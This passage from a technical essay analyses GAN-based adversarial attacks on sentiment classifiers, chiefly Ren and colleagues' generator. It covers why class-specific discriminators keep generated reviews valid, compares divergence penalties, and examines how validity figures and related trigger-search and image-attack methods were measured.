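| Attack weight φ | a warm, funny film | a quietly devastating film | not a dull minute in it | a bad, bad film | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
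| 1 | 6% | 59% | 34% | 0.5% | 35% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 15% | 81% | 4.6% | 85% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 2% | 80% | 18% | 98% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 100% |

Raising the attack weight φ from 0 to 5 mostly helps, because the generator replaces reviews that the classifier gets right with "not a dull minute in it", a valid attack. Its share peaks at about 85%, near φ = 6.8. Beyond that, the generator mostly replaces valid attacks with invalid ones. The attack success rate keeps rising, so choosing a setting by that rate alone would lead to the worst one in the table.

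The discriminator is a soft guard, in that it makes the keyword flip expensive without forbidding it. The ratio of "a bad, bad film" to "not a dull minute in it" in the output is

(0.001/0.099) × (0.99/0.70)^φ.

The first factor comes from the discriminator and makes the insult 99 times rarer than the alternative. The second comes from the classifier and grows by a factor of 1.41 with each extra unit of φ, the attack weight. The insult becomes the more common of the two once φ passes about 13. If the insult were ten times rarer in the real data, that threshold would rise only to about 20, because rarity multiplies the ratio once, while φ is an exponent.

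Confident mistakes on real text help much more. If the classifier gave "not a dull minute in it" a 95% probability of being negative, instead of 70%, the insult would not match it until φ reached about 111, because the generator would gain almost nothing by switching from a valid text that already fools the classifier to an invalid one. A discriminator should therefore work best against a classifier that makes confident errors on realistic text. If all the classifier's errors are low-confidence, a high attack weight leads the generator back to the obvious keywords.

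The formula also suppresses valid texts that are unusual. *SAGE* (2026), a paper about training language models to reason, criticises the same KL penalty for favouring outputs that were already likely under the starting model and suppressing rare ones. In the example, if a fifth positive review were as rare as "a bad, bad film" and fooled the classifier as thoroughly, it would get the same share. The discriminator penalises both for being rare and cannot detect that one of them is praise.

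### What changes with the original GAN objective

The reweighting formula depends on the reverse KL divergence, whereas the original game leads to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The two differ a good deal as guards against keywords, although people often treat them as interchangeable. *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) cites earlier experiments in which the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaved like reverse KL, and the generators produced too little variety.

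The reverse KL divergence has no upper limit, while the discriminator's term in the original game, 2·JSD, never exceeds 1.39. In the example, a generator that only wrote "a bad, bad film" would have a reverse KL divergence of log 1000, or 6.9, from the real reviews, and this would keep growing if the phrase became rarer in those reviews. Its 2·JSD would be 1.38, which is so close to the maximum that making the phrase rarer would add almost nothing.

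Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, work out the exact optimum for a reward combined with a Jensen-Shannon penalty. Their subject is language models that settle on a single method of solving mathematics problems, but the calculation carries over. In the terms used here, it gives

q(x) = p(x) · γ(x)/(2 − γ(x)), where γ(x) ∝ f(wrong | x)^φ.

As γ(x) approaches 2, the denominator approaches zero and the text's share rises sharply, even if the text is very rare in real data. In the four-text example, "a bad, bad film" already makes up about 55% of the output at φ = 1, where the reverse KL formula gives 0.5%. "Not a dull minute in it" peaks at about 43%, near φ = 0.55. A middle weight is still best, but the peak is half as high as with reverse KL and comes at a much lower weight.

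Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed strength of either kind of penalty, a large enough gap between the best reward and the second best pushes nearly all the probability onto the best option. This happens in the four-text example under both divergences, though the gap must be much larger under the reverse KL divergence.

Real training follows neither formula exactly, because both assume a generator that can represent any distribution and a discriminator that is always the best possible. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), on GANs, says that the convergence results don't apply to neural networks, because they depend on adjusting the distributions directly, whereas training adjusts network weights. *The relativistic discriminator* adds that the usual training steps don't resemble minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Minimising it would bring the scores of real and generated items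 together at 50%, but in practice the generator's updates push the scores of generated items toward 100% without lowering the scores of real ones. Sønderby and colleagues attribute much of the instability of GAN training to a complete lack of overlap between real and generated items, which lets many different discriminators separate them perfectly.

The discriminator also has access only to a few thousand real reviews, not to p itself. If it memorised them, it would reject every new sentence, including good ones. It has to generalise, for instance by learning that positive reviews seldom contain "bad", and it will generalise wrongly in places. The formulas therefore indicate the direction of the forces and that some middle weight is best, but the example's values of φ don't carry over to a real system, where the losses have different scales.

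### Why a reconstruction loss guards less well

The term that rewards Ren and colleagues' generator for reproducing real reviews is called the reconstruction loss. An encoder turns a real review into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the generator has to reproduce the review from the code. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, write this loss as

L_rec = −log P(x | code of x).

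The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the generator gives to the real review, so it is higher when the generator makes real sentences less probable. It isn't calculated from the sentence that the generator produces.

Replacing one word with "bad" can add little to the reconstruction loss. If the generator gives each correct word of a twelve-word positive review a probability of 90%, this loss is 1.26. If training then lowers "riveting" to 40% and raises "bad" to 50% in the same position, the loss rises by only 0.81, because the other eleven words are unaffected and the correct word is still fairly likely. But if the generator writes the most probable word in each position, it now writes "bad" instead of "riveting" every time. If this raises the classifier's probability of "negative" from 1% to 50%, the attack loss falls by 3.9. Even at an attack weight of 1, the change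 lowers the total loss by about 3.1.

The reconstruction loss also doesn't depend on which wrong word replaces the right one. Moving 50% of the probability from "riveting" to "gripping" would raise the loss by the same 0.81 as moving it to "bad". A discriminator treats the two swaps differently because "gripping" is common in praise and "bad" is not. It also receives the generated review as a whole, at least in its blurred form, while the reconstruction loss adds up separate scores for each word. In Ren and colleagues' training, the generator predicts each word from the real preceding words, so the loss never covers what the generator would write after its own "bad".

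Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give a simple example of a model that assigns high probability to real data but generates implausible output. Suppose the model treats all human ages from zero to some maximum as equally likely. The oldest living person was 119 when they wrote, and any lower maximum would give that person's age zero probability. The maximum that makes the real population most probable is therefore 119, but about 17% of the people the model then generates are over 100. A lower maximum would produce much more believable ages.

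The probability a generator gives to real data corresponds to KL(p‖q), which weights by the real texts, while reverse KL, KL(q‖p), weights by the generated ones. If a generator writes "a bad, bad film" half the time and otherwise copies the real reviews in the four-text example faithfully, KL(p‖q) is only 0.69, because each real review is half as likely under the generator as in the real data. KL(q‖p) is 2.8, because half of the output is a text people hardly ever write.

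This can't be the whole explanation, however, because 2·JSD for the same generator is only 0.43. In theory, a discriminator in the original game gives weaker protection than an ideal measure of the probability of real text. Its practical advantage must have another source, most likely that it responds to generated text, where the overused word appears.

Zhao and colleagues found some indirect evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good output. They compared an ordinary autoencoder, trained only on reconstruction, with one that also had an adversarial term. Samples from the ordinary autoencoder had a perplexity of 87.8, and samples from the adversarial one had 44.3 (lower is better). A plain language model with no adversarial training did better than both, at 18.8. The evidence is indirect because the adversarial term compared codes, not finished sentences, and the experiment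 didn't test validity.

That last number fits the main argument of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, who think GANs are unnecessary for text because a strong enough generator doesn't need a discriminator. They prove that for a broad family of models, including neural networks with the usual softmax output layer, the model that makes real data most probable is also the one hardest to tell from real data by the features it uses. The ages example goes wrong only because a flat distribution models human ages so poorly.

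Their proof covers generators whose only task is to imitate real text. If such a generator is flexible enough, every one of these divergences is minimized at q = p. Adding an attack loss rules out that solution, because the generator has to depart from real text to lower that loss. The training term then determines which departures are penalized least, and a reconstruction loss gives one of its smallest penalties for replacing a real reviewer's "riveting" with "bad".

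## What happened when the discriminators were removed?

Ren and colleagues trained their system with and without the discriminators. The generated reviews fooled the target classifier more than 90% of the time in both cases, but about three quarters were valid with discriminators and only about one in seven without them. This is the most direct test of whether discriminators improve validity, though it probably relies on hand checks of only about 400 reviews.

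### How the generator writes a review

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder turns each real review into a range of possible codes (hence "variational"), and a decoder rebuilds the review from one of those codes and a class (hence "conditional").

Both halves are gated recurrent units (GRUs), small neural networks that process a text one word at a time and carry a running summary of it as a list of numbers. From the encoder's final summary, two further layers compute a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code. The code is then

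z = μ + σ·ε,

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Training minimises

L_VAE = −E[log p(x | z)] + α·KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, 1)).

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second keeps the distribution of codes for each review, q(z | x), close to the standard normal distribution. For each number in the code, this penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, and 3.8 when μ is 2 and σ is 0.1. Without it, the encoder would shrink σ to almost zero and give every review its own precise code. A code drawn at random would then probably fall between these codes, where the decoder has not been trained.

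During training, the decoder sees the real preceding words and can predict the next word fairly well without the code, so it tends to ignore the code. Ren and colleagues counter this by raising α gradually from 0 to 1 and by hiding some of the preceding words at random. The system joins a vector for the class to z and uses the result to set the decoder's starting state, so a decoder that ignored its starting state would ignore both the code and the requested class.

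Once trained, the system generates new reviews without the encoder. The operator draws z at random and picks a class, and the decoder generates one word at a time, now using its own earlier words as input. It uses beam search, which keeps several likely partial sentences and extends the best of them until one reaches an end marker.

### The target classifier and the training loop

The target is a TextCNN, a small classifier that Kim (2014) introduced in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*. It slides filters along the review, and each filter responds to a pattern in a few neighbouring words. Kim used 300 filters, 100 each for spans of three, four and five words. The classifier keeps only each filter's strongest response in the review, and a final layer turns these 300 numbers into class probabilities. The rest of the review can't lower a maximum, so one strongly worded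 phrase can have a large effect even in a long text.

One generated review seems to exploit this. It was meant to be positive and reads "theres no reason to be disappointed", but the classifier gave it a 99% probability of being negative. If Ren and colleagues kept Kim's filter widths, only the five-word filters could cover both "no" and "disappointed". The narrower filters would respond to phrases such as "to be disappointed". The attack is valid because a person would read the review as positive despite the negative word.

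The discriminators are plain feed-forward networks that receive the generator's word choices through the Gumbel-softmax. The generator minimises the joint loss

L_joint = L_VAE + φ·L_adv + Σ L_disc,

where L_adv is the attack loss, φ is the attack weight and L_disc is the original GAN objective for one class. As printed, the sum starts at class 1 although the classes start at 0, which would leave one discriminator out. This is presumably a slip, since Ren and colleagues describe one for every class.

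Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the generator on real reviews with L_VAE alone, and train the target classifier.
2. Freeze the classifier's weights.
3. For each class, take a batch of real reviews and have the generator reconstruct them with that class's vector.
4. Adjust the discriminators to separate the real reviews from the reconstructions.
5. Adjust the generator to lower the joint loss, then go back to step 3 until the training settles.

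This takes about one hour for the smaller collection of reviews and three for the larger.

In step 3, the discriminators receive reconstructions of real reviews, which the decoder produces using the real preceding words. They never receive a review generated from a random code. The experiment therefore also depends on whether improvements learned during reconstruction carry over when the generator has to continue from its own words.

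The discriminators might also have been able to tell real reviews from generated ones by blur alone, because Ren and colleagues don't mention blurring the real reviews to match, as Kusner and Hernández-Lobato did. But the large improvement in validity suggests that the discriminators learned to detect more than blur.

### The results

Ren and colleagues removed the discriminators and their term in the loss, then trained the system again. They used two standard collections, Rotten Tomatoes (10,662 short reviews, half of them positive) and IMDB (50,000 longer ones). The table's rows with discriminators match their results for an attack weight of 7, so they presumably used that weight here. The table also includes the pretrained generator, which had neither discriminators nor an attack loss.

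| Reviews | Training | Attack success rate | Reported perplexity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | pretrained generator only | 10.3% | 2.40 | 31% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | attack loss, no discriminators | 94.1% | 7.32 | 15% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | attack loss and discriminators | 90.2% | 2.79 | 75% |
| IMDB | pretrained generator only | 20.1% | 2.53 | 21% |
| IMDB | attack loss, no discriminators | 94.3% | 7.41 | 12% |
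| IMDB | attack loss and discriminators | 93.9% | 2.88 | 73% |

Adding the discriminators raised validity by about 60 percentage points on both collections and lowered the attack success rate by 3.9 points on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.4 on IMDB. An attack weight of 7 didn't overwhelm the original GAN objective's penalty, even though that penalty has an upper limit. Perhaps the reconstruction loss also constrained the generator, or perhaps a real generator can't switch freely to whichever text scores best.

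Text can be valid and still be badly written. One Rotten Tomatoes review from the full system, meant to be negative, starts "sandra bullock fish out into a dark and poorly executed story about about about" and ends with a remark about a "joyful teacher". The classifier gave it an 89% probability of being positive. "Poorly executed" makes the opinion clear enough, but the review doesn't read like the work of a competent reviewer. An IMDB review meant to be positive opens with "a lot of fun to watch" and later repeats "in a limb" five times.

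The system can also rewrite existing reviews. When it did, it fooled the classifier 87.1% of the time on Rotten Tomatoes and 92.8% on IMDB, slightly more often than TextBugger, an attack that misspells words or replaces them with synonyms (85.1% and 90.5%). Ren and colleagues give the attack weight as 9 when they describe this experiment and as 5 when they report its results. They don't compare the two methods on validity.

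In one rewritten IMDB review, the system changed "read the novel" to "love the book" in a sentence that went on "some years ago". Ren and colleagues call this substitution fluent, but "love the book" fits awkwardly with "some years ago". The review still ends with "i think it sucks", so a reader would call it negative, but the classifier's prediction changed from 98% negative to 94% positive.

The full system doesn't seem to have produced valid text by copying real reviews. Ren and colleagues generated a million texts and found that, on average, under 18% of the four-word sequences in each one occurred in the training data. They don't give the same figure for new reviews by people, which would show how much overlap to expect. A text can also have little overlap because it contains nonsense, such as "fish out into a dark".

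### How far to trust the validity figures

If Ren and colleagues checked 100 reviews for each version without discriminators, as they did for each attack weight, the 95% confidence intervals for Rotten Tomatoes are about 66–83% with discriminators and 9–23% without. For IMDB they are 64–81% and 7–20%. Chance in which reviews were picked can't explain gaps this large. But the intervals don't cover differences between training runs, and Ren and colleagues report a single result for each setting. GAN training is unstable enough that a second run might have been noticeably better or worse.

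They also don't report how many people judged the reviews, how often the judges agreed, or whether the judges knew which version had written each one. This matters for a text like "i was thoroughly impressed with this movie was that it was so bad", from one of their examples of a successful attack. The intended class was negative, but the classifier gave "positive" a 97% probability, and some readers would agree that it is positive.

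Other researchers have reported more about their judges. For *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019), three workers labelled each of 100 texts that had fooled the classifier, and 94.6% of their labels matched the original class. For *Q-FAKER* (2025), four evaluators judged the label, meaning and naturalness of each text separately. Both attacks start from an existing text, which makes it easier to keep the class, so neither provides a fair standard for judging the 75%.

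Even a judge who wanted the discriminators to work would have had to misjudge about 60 of every 100 reviews to create the whole gap. The 75% figure may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks, because Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers gave the official label to only 89% of unaltered reviews. Ren and colleagues didn't include real reviews in their check for comparison.

It is also unclear what the percentages count. Ren and colleagues' definition of validity includes fooling the classifier, so the valid share of all generated reviews can't exceed the attack success rate. Yet at an attack weight of 1 on Rotten Tomatoes, they report 74% validity when only 24.5% of the reviews fooled the classifier. So the 75% in the table can't be the share of all generated reviews that both fooled the classifier and kept their class. Either the judges ignored the classifier's label, or they read only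 reviews that had already fooled it.

The meaning of the pretrained generator's 31% depends on which texts the judges read. If they read a random sample of everything it wrote, it expressed the requested class less than a third of the time, even before training with an attack loss. This is possible, because Ren and colleagues describe its reviews as tending to be neutral, and its decoder may have partly ignored the class. The discriminators would then have both undone the damage from the attack loss, which lowered validity by only 16 points (from 31% to 15%), and trained the generator to express an opinion.

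If the judges read only reviews that had fooled the classifier, the 31% applies to an unusual tenth of the pretrained generator's output. In many of those reviews, the generator would have written the wrong class and the classifier would have labeled it correctly.

The numbers fit the second interpretation better. The classifier agreed with the requested class on about 90% of the pretrained generator's reviews, so it would be odd for human readers to agree on only 31% of a sample drawn from all of them. However, Ren and colleagues say that they picked from the "generated texts", which suggests that they did sample from all of them. Under either interpretation, the discriminators made a large difference, and the attack success rate was nearly the same with and without them.

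### Were obvious keywords to blame?

Ren and colleagues attribute the low validity without discriminators to the keyword flip. The validity figures are consistent with this, but they didn't count how many invalid reviews contained such words or print any reviews generated without discriminators.

The perplexity figures suggest that more than a few words changed. Perplexity is usually the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, but Ren and colleagues' formula leaves out the exponential. The reported numbers are probably logarithms, because an actual perplexity of 2.79 would mean that predicting each word was as hard as choosing among fewer than three equally likely options, which is implausible for movie reviews. If they are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 16 with discriminators and 1,500 without on Rotten Tomatoes, and about 18 and 1,650 on IMDB.

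On this interpretation, removing the discriminators added 4.53 to the average negative log-probability per word on both collections. Kim gives the average length of a Rotten Tomatoes review as 20 words, so the total for a generated review of that length would rise by about 91. If three inserted words accounted for the whole increase, each would have to be roughly ten trillion times less likely than the word it replaced. A sensible language model wouldn't assign "bad" anywhere near that low a probability in a movie review, even allowing for some effect on the surrounding words.

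The reviews produced without discriminators must therefore have been strange throughout. They may have been packed with sentiment words, like the "spiritless ill-constructed ill-conceived" string that Singla and colleagues' search produced, which would be an extreme form of the keyword flip. Or they may have been mostly unreadable, in which case judges would have rejected them for having no clear class.

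If the reviews were unreadable, anything that kept the generator writing ordinary English might have recovered some of the lost validity, even without the discriminators. The pretrained generator is evidence against this, since its reviews had the lowest perplexity of all and still scored only 31% and 21% for validity. But that evidence is weak if the judges read only the reviews that had fooled the classifier. A count of sentiment words in the invalid reviews, or even a few printed examples, would have settled much of this.

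The perplexity scores have another weakness. Ren and colleagues computed them with a language model trained on the same reviews as the generator, and they generated the text with beam search, which selects for likely word sequences. Both choices lower perplexity without necessarily making the text better to read. For instance, once a phrase such as "in a limb" has occurred a few times, a language model may well assign the next repetition a high probability.

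### One small classifier

All the results come from attacks on one classifier design, on one two-class task. The classifier was also fairly weak. It labelled 70.6% of ordinary Rotten Tomatoes reviews correctly, while Kim reported between 76.1% and 81.5% for the same design on the same collection. Kim trained on a slightly larger share of the reviews, and Kim's better versions started from word vectors learned from a very large number of news articles. On IMDB, Ren and colleagues' classifier reached 81.7%.

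A generator has many ways to produce valid attacks against a classifier that gets three in ten real reviews wrong, because it can imitate the kind of review the classifier already gets wrong. Ren and colleagues' experiment can't show how valid or successful the attacks would be against a classifier that made few mistakes on realistic text.

### Retraining the classifier on the generated reviews

Ren and colleagues also used the generated reviews to defend the classifier. For Rotten Tomatoes, they added 4,000 reviews, labelled with their intended classes, to the classifier's training data and kept another 1,000 for testing. For IMDB, they added 8,000 and kept 2,000. They repeated this for each attack weight from 1 to 7.

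The original classifier misclassified all the generated test reviews, presumably because Ren and colleagues had selected reviews that fooled it. After retraining, accuracy on these reviews was 94.4% to 97.1% for Rotten Tomatoes and 93.9% to 96.0% for IMDB. Accuracy on ordinary reviews changed by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

These high scores are harder to explain than they look. Suppose that a quarter of the generated reviews were invalid, as the manual check suggests. A classifier that judged sentiment exactly as people do would then match the intended class only 75% of the time. The retrained one matched it about 95% of the time, so it must have given the intended class to at least a fifth of the reviews that people would have labelled differently, or not at all. (That fifth is a share of all the test reviews.)

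The classifier most likely learned to recognise patterns in the generator's text. The training and test reviews came from the same generator, and certain phrases or mistakes may have been more common in reviews intended for one class than in those for another. If reviews meant to be negative often mentioned something "joyful" in broken English, the classifier could learn to label that combination negative. Real reviews rarely contain such combinations, which would explain why accuracy on them hardly changed.

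A stronger test would be to train a new generator against the retrained classifier and see whether the generator still found valid attacks. Ren and colleagues didn't do this or try other attacks, such as TextBugger, on the retrained classifier. Morris and colleagues' classifier was about as easy to attack after similar retraining as before.

Ren and colleagues compared reviews written from scratch with rewritten ones as training data. With equal numbers of added reviews, up to 5,400, the two gave similar accuracy on generated test reviews, reaching about 90%. They argue that writing from scratch is still better because it can supply any number of reviews at a low attack weight, which makes the text more fluent. A rewriting attack has only a limited number of originals to work from, so it needs a higher attack weight to get enough successes.

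### Later work

Ren and colleagues presented their system at ECAI, a European AI conference, in 2020. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment without discriminators. Later researchers have mostly switched to generators that start from a pretrained language model. For example, *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) trains a paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that favours valid adversarial texts.

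In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) say that earlier methods for generating adversarial text often lack public code or detailed documentation. They used ChatGPT to write the text instead of training a generator. Their targets were classifiers that scan social media for news of security threats. They gave ChatGPT real tweets about security and told it to write similar ones that weren't about security. A TextCNN-style classifier flagged 97% of the generated tweets as security news, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, flagged 75%.

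Many of the tweets generated with Shafee and colleagues' first instructions still had security content, so a classifier was right to flag them. They revised the instructions five times to forbid such content. Three analysts, who knew that the tweets were fake, then picked out the ones that resembled real security news. This tested how convincing the tweets were but didn't establish that they were valid. For that, readers would have to say that the tweets weren't about security, and they may be less likely to say so the more convincing a tweet is.

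None of this later work isolates the discriminator's contribution as Ren and colleagues' experiment did. But their experiment removed the discriminators for positive and negative reviews together, so it can't show whether a single discriminator, trained on real reviews of both kinds, would have worked just as well.

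## Why does the discriminator need to know the intended class?

A discriminator that learns from all real reviews will accept a well-written negative review, because many real reviews are negative. If the intended class is positive, that review also has a low attack loss. A generator could therefore get a low loss from both networks by criticising the film in good English. Ren and colleagues guarded against this with a separate discriminator for each class.

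### The four texts with a class-blind discriminator

The earlier four-text example shows how much the class matters. Suppose a class-blind discriminator learns from unlabeled real reviews, half of them positive and half negative. "A bad, bad film" makes up a tenth of the negative reviews, and the other three texts never occur among them. The phrase then makes up about 5% of all real reviews, compared with 0.1% of the positive ones. The table uses the same reweighting formula as before, with an attack weight of 5, and shows each text's share among the four.

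| Text | Human reading | Class-specific discriminator | Class-blind discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| a warm, funny film | positive | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| a quietly devastating film | positive | 15% | 3% |
| not a dull minute in it | positive | 81% | 14% |
| a bad, bad film | negative | 4.6% | 83% |

The attack success rate rises from 85% to 97%, while the valid attack rate falls from 81% to 14%. The full result is worse, because the table leaves out the other nine tenths of the negative reviews. If the classifier gives each of those a 95% probability of being negative, then 98% of the generator's output is negative and only 2% is "not a dull minute in it". Changing the attack weight raises that text's share to at most about 6%, compared with a peak of about 85% with a class-specific discriminator.

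A generator that writes for both classes can exploit a class-blind discriminator even more simply, by writing negative reviews when asked for positive ones and vice versa. If the reviews are realistic, its output as a whole matches real reviews exactly, so the discriminator can do no better than guess. The attack success rate would equal the target classifier's ordinary accuracy, since every correct label would count as a success. Against Ren and colleagues' classifiers, this generator would score 70.6% on Rotten Tomatoes and 81.7% on IMDB, though none of its texts would be valid. A generator that wrote equally realistic reviews of the requested class would score only 29.4% and 18.3%.

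Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, give a formula that separates the two things a discriminator has to check. Let p stand for real data, q for generated data, x for a text and y for its class, which for a generated text is the class that the operator requested. The log-odds of the best discriminator that receives both x and y are

log [p(x, y)/q(x, y)] = log [p(y | x)/q(y | x)] + log [p(x)/q(x)].

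A class-blind discriminator can learn only the last term, which measures realism. The term before it compares the share of real copies of the text that belong to class y with the share of generated copies that were written for class y. In the example, 1% of the real copies of "a bad, bad film" are labelled positive. If the generator writes the phrase only when the operator asks for a positive review, the class term is log 0.01, or −4.6, which divides the odds that the text is real by about 100. Training a separate discriminator for each class gives the same total when both classes are equally common.

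### Fluent phrases that ignore the class

Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), by Song, Yu and colleagues, is the closest thing to a class-blind attack on sentiment classifiers. It uses an autoencoder combined with a GAN, trained on general text instead of reviews. The GAN turns a vector of random noise into a code, and the decoder turns the code into a phrase. NUTS puts this phrase in front of many reviews, computes how small changes to the noise would affect the classifier's loss, and moves the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's errors.

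After each step, NUTS pulls the noise vector back if it has moved more than a fixed distance from its starting point, because unusual vectors tend to produce broken English. The search runs for 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points. NUTS then ranks the resulting phrases by combining the classifier's accuracy on the attacked reviews with the phrase's loss under GPT-2, a general language model.

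The training, the distance limit and the ranking all favour natural English, but none of them accounts for sentiment. Song, Yu and colleagues therefore still had to ban sentiment words, and some criticism got through even then. One of their five-word triggers, "a flat explosion empty over", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 26%, but it contains "flat" and "empty", which reviewers use to criticise films.

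The preference for fluency also did little to restrict the attack. Removing the GPT-2 ranking raised the GPT-2 loss of the eight-word trigger for positive reviews from 6.85 to 8.80, but barely changed the classifier's accuracy under attack, which went from 27.0% to 26.8%. Among 256 candidate triggers for negative reviews, fluency and attack strength were almost uncorrelated. The search could therefore probably find fluent insults as easily as fluent nonsense, as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" suggests.

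Crowd workers judged a NUTS trigger more natural than one from Wallace and colleagues' method in 77.78% of comparisons, and in 61.16% when the triggers appeared in front of a text. Their ratings of single texts also favoured NUTS, but the workers weren't asked about the class in either task.

Fluency may even make some attacks less valid. Song, Yu and colleagues also attacked a natural language inference classifier by putting triggers in front of hypotheses that followed from their premises. The trigger "He was jailed" reduced accuracy on these from about 90% to 0.06%. But it adds a claim that the premise probably doesn't support, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the new hypothesis no longer follows. Readers can ignore unrelated words more easily than a clear statement. The added claim can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though, because the best of 256 random three-word strings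 reduced it to 0.36%.

An attack without labels can also try to preserve the class by staying close to an existing text. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained a GAN on unlabelled data, then searched for the code closest to the original text's code that produced a text with a different prediction from the classifier. In one case, the premise was "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis was "The man is walking his dog", which contradicts it. Against the most accurate of three classifiers, the search replaced the hypothesis with "A man is winning a race", and the classifier changed its answer to "neutral". A man who is grilling is presumably not winning a race, so this may be a valid attack, but the search did nothing to ensure that the new hypothesis would still contradict the premise, beyond staying close to the original.

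The method relies on what the paper calls an "implicit assumption" that a small enough move keeps the class. This assumption becomes less safe as classifiers improve, because the search has to move further. In a small study, readers found 81% of the altered hypotheses similar to the originals when the classifier had 70% accuracy, but only 58% when it had 89%. The readers again rated grammar and similarity without giving a class.

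### Ways to supply the class

Separate discriminators are one of several designs that use class labels. *Feature-aware conditional GAN for category text generation* (2023) describes a discriminator with two outputs, one for whether a sentence is real and one for its category. The first pushes the generator towards realistic sentences, and the second penalises sentences of the wrong category.

*Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (2017) offers some evidence that the class needs its own training signal. A generator guided by a sentiment discriminator produced the requested sentiment more reliably than one that learned sentiment only by reconstructing labelled sentences. This fits the low validity of Ren and colleagues' pretrained generator, which also learned only from reconstruction. However, the 2017 experiment used another sentiment classifier, not human readers, to measure success.

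No published experiment seems to compare class-specific with class-blind discriminators for adversarial text. Ren and colleagues tested their method without any discriminators, which doesn't show whether a discriminator needs to know the class. The closest comparison is in *Style Transformer* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2019), which trained a model to reverse a review's sentiment while keeping its subject.

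They tried two discriminators, both of which use the class. The first takes a sentence and a sentiment, and outputs whether they match. The second takes only the sentence and labels it with one of the sentiments or with an extra class for generated text. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the model produced the requested sentiment 93.7% of the time with the first discriminator and 87.7% with the second. On movie reviews, the figures were 86.6% and 80.3%.

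When Dai and colleagues removed the discriminator, the model copied its input, and its output had the intended sentiment only 3.3% of the time. The copied sentences were natural because people had written them. A discriminator that did not know the intended class could not have corrected this, because it would have received only real reviews and exact copies of them.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a text generator can produce realistic text of the wrong class. It is weaker evidence about validity, because the sentiment scores came from a classifier trained on the same reviews as the discriminator, and the generator had no target classifier to fool. An attack loss should make it more important for the discriminator to know the class, since the loss directly rewards the wrong class, but nobody has measured how much more important.

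### An auxiliary classifier for images

Song, Kushman and colleagues attacked image classifiers using a GAN with an auxiliary classifier, a separate network that learns to recognise the classes from real images. During training, the generator has to produce images that the discriminator scores as real and that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the requested class.

The attack then keeps the generator's weights fixed and searches for a noise vector z that makes it draw a misleading image. If x is the image that the generator draws from z and the intended class, the search minimises

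L = −log f(wrong | x) + λ₁·R(z) − λ₂·log c(intended | x).

The first term is the attack loss for the target classifier f. The second, R(z), penalises any number in z that moves more than a small distance from its random starting value. The third is small when the auxiliary classifier c still assigns the image to the intended class. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

Two of the target classifiers, which read handwritten digits, had certified defences. These guarantee mathematically that, for most test images, no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, but the guarantee doesn't apply to images generated from scratch. For each digit, Song, Kushman and colleagues generated 1,000 images that fooled the classifier. The crowd workers' majority vote matched the intended digit for 86.6% of the images against one defence and 88.8% against the other.

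These figures are reported as success rates, but every image had already fooled the classifier, so they measure validity. The same kind of vote gave the right answer for 99.6% of real digits. Validity was much lower for images meant to be a 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%. In a separate test, workers shown a generated digit beside a real one picked out the generated digit 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So most of the images were valid, even though people could often tell they were artificial.

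The paper's list of settings gives λ₂, the weight on the auxiliary classifier's term in the search, as zero for both of these attacks. The auxiliary classifier had helped to train the generator but played no part in choosing the images. The digits stayed valid because the generator had already learned to draw the requested class and the search stayed near its starting point.

Song, Kushman and colleagues suggest that this can work because their generator turns a few numbers, z, into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. Under strong assumptions, a small change in z should therefore be more likely to mislead the classifier than to make the generator draw the wrong digit. A similar attack on text would need a generator that reliably writes text of the requested class, and Ren and colleagues' pretrained generator probably didn't do so.

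The attacks on classifiers of house numbers and celebrity faces did use the auxiliary term, with a weight of 100, and 84.2% and 91.1% of the images were valid, respectively. These rates are close to those for handwritten digits without the term, but the images and classifiers were different, so the comparison can't show what the term contributed.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *AT-GAN* that satisfying an auxiliary classifier doesn't make an image realistic either. Their attack starts with a generator trained to produce images of the requested class. It then adjusts a copy of this generator to fool the target, while keeping each image close to what the original produces from the same noise.

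Miyato and Koyama add that an auxiliary classifier may steer the generator towards examples that are especially easy to classify. When they trained such a GAN on 1,000 classes of photographs, it eventually produced only one image for most classes. With reviews, the generator would favour "a wonderful, wonderful film" over "not a dull minute in it", although an attack needs text like the second. A class-specific discriminator compares generated reviews with the whole range of real positive ones, including those that are hard to classify.

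### When both networks make the same mistakes

The λ₂ term depends on Song, Kushman and colleagues' hypothesis that the auxiliary classifier would be "relatively uncorrelated" with the target, and so would usually be right about the images that the target got wrong.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 texts meant to be positive, and the target classifier labels all of them negative. Human readers would call 200 of them positive, which makes those valid attacks, and the other 800 negative. A second classifier, used to pick out the positive texts, wrongly accepts 5% of the negative ones, or 40.

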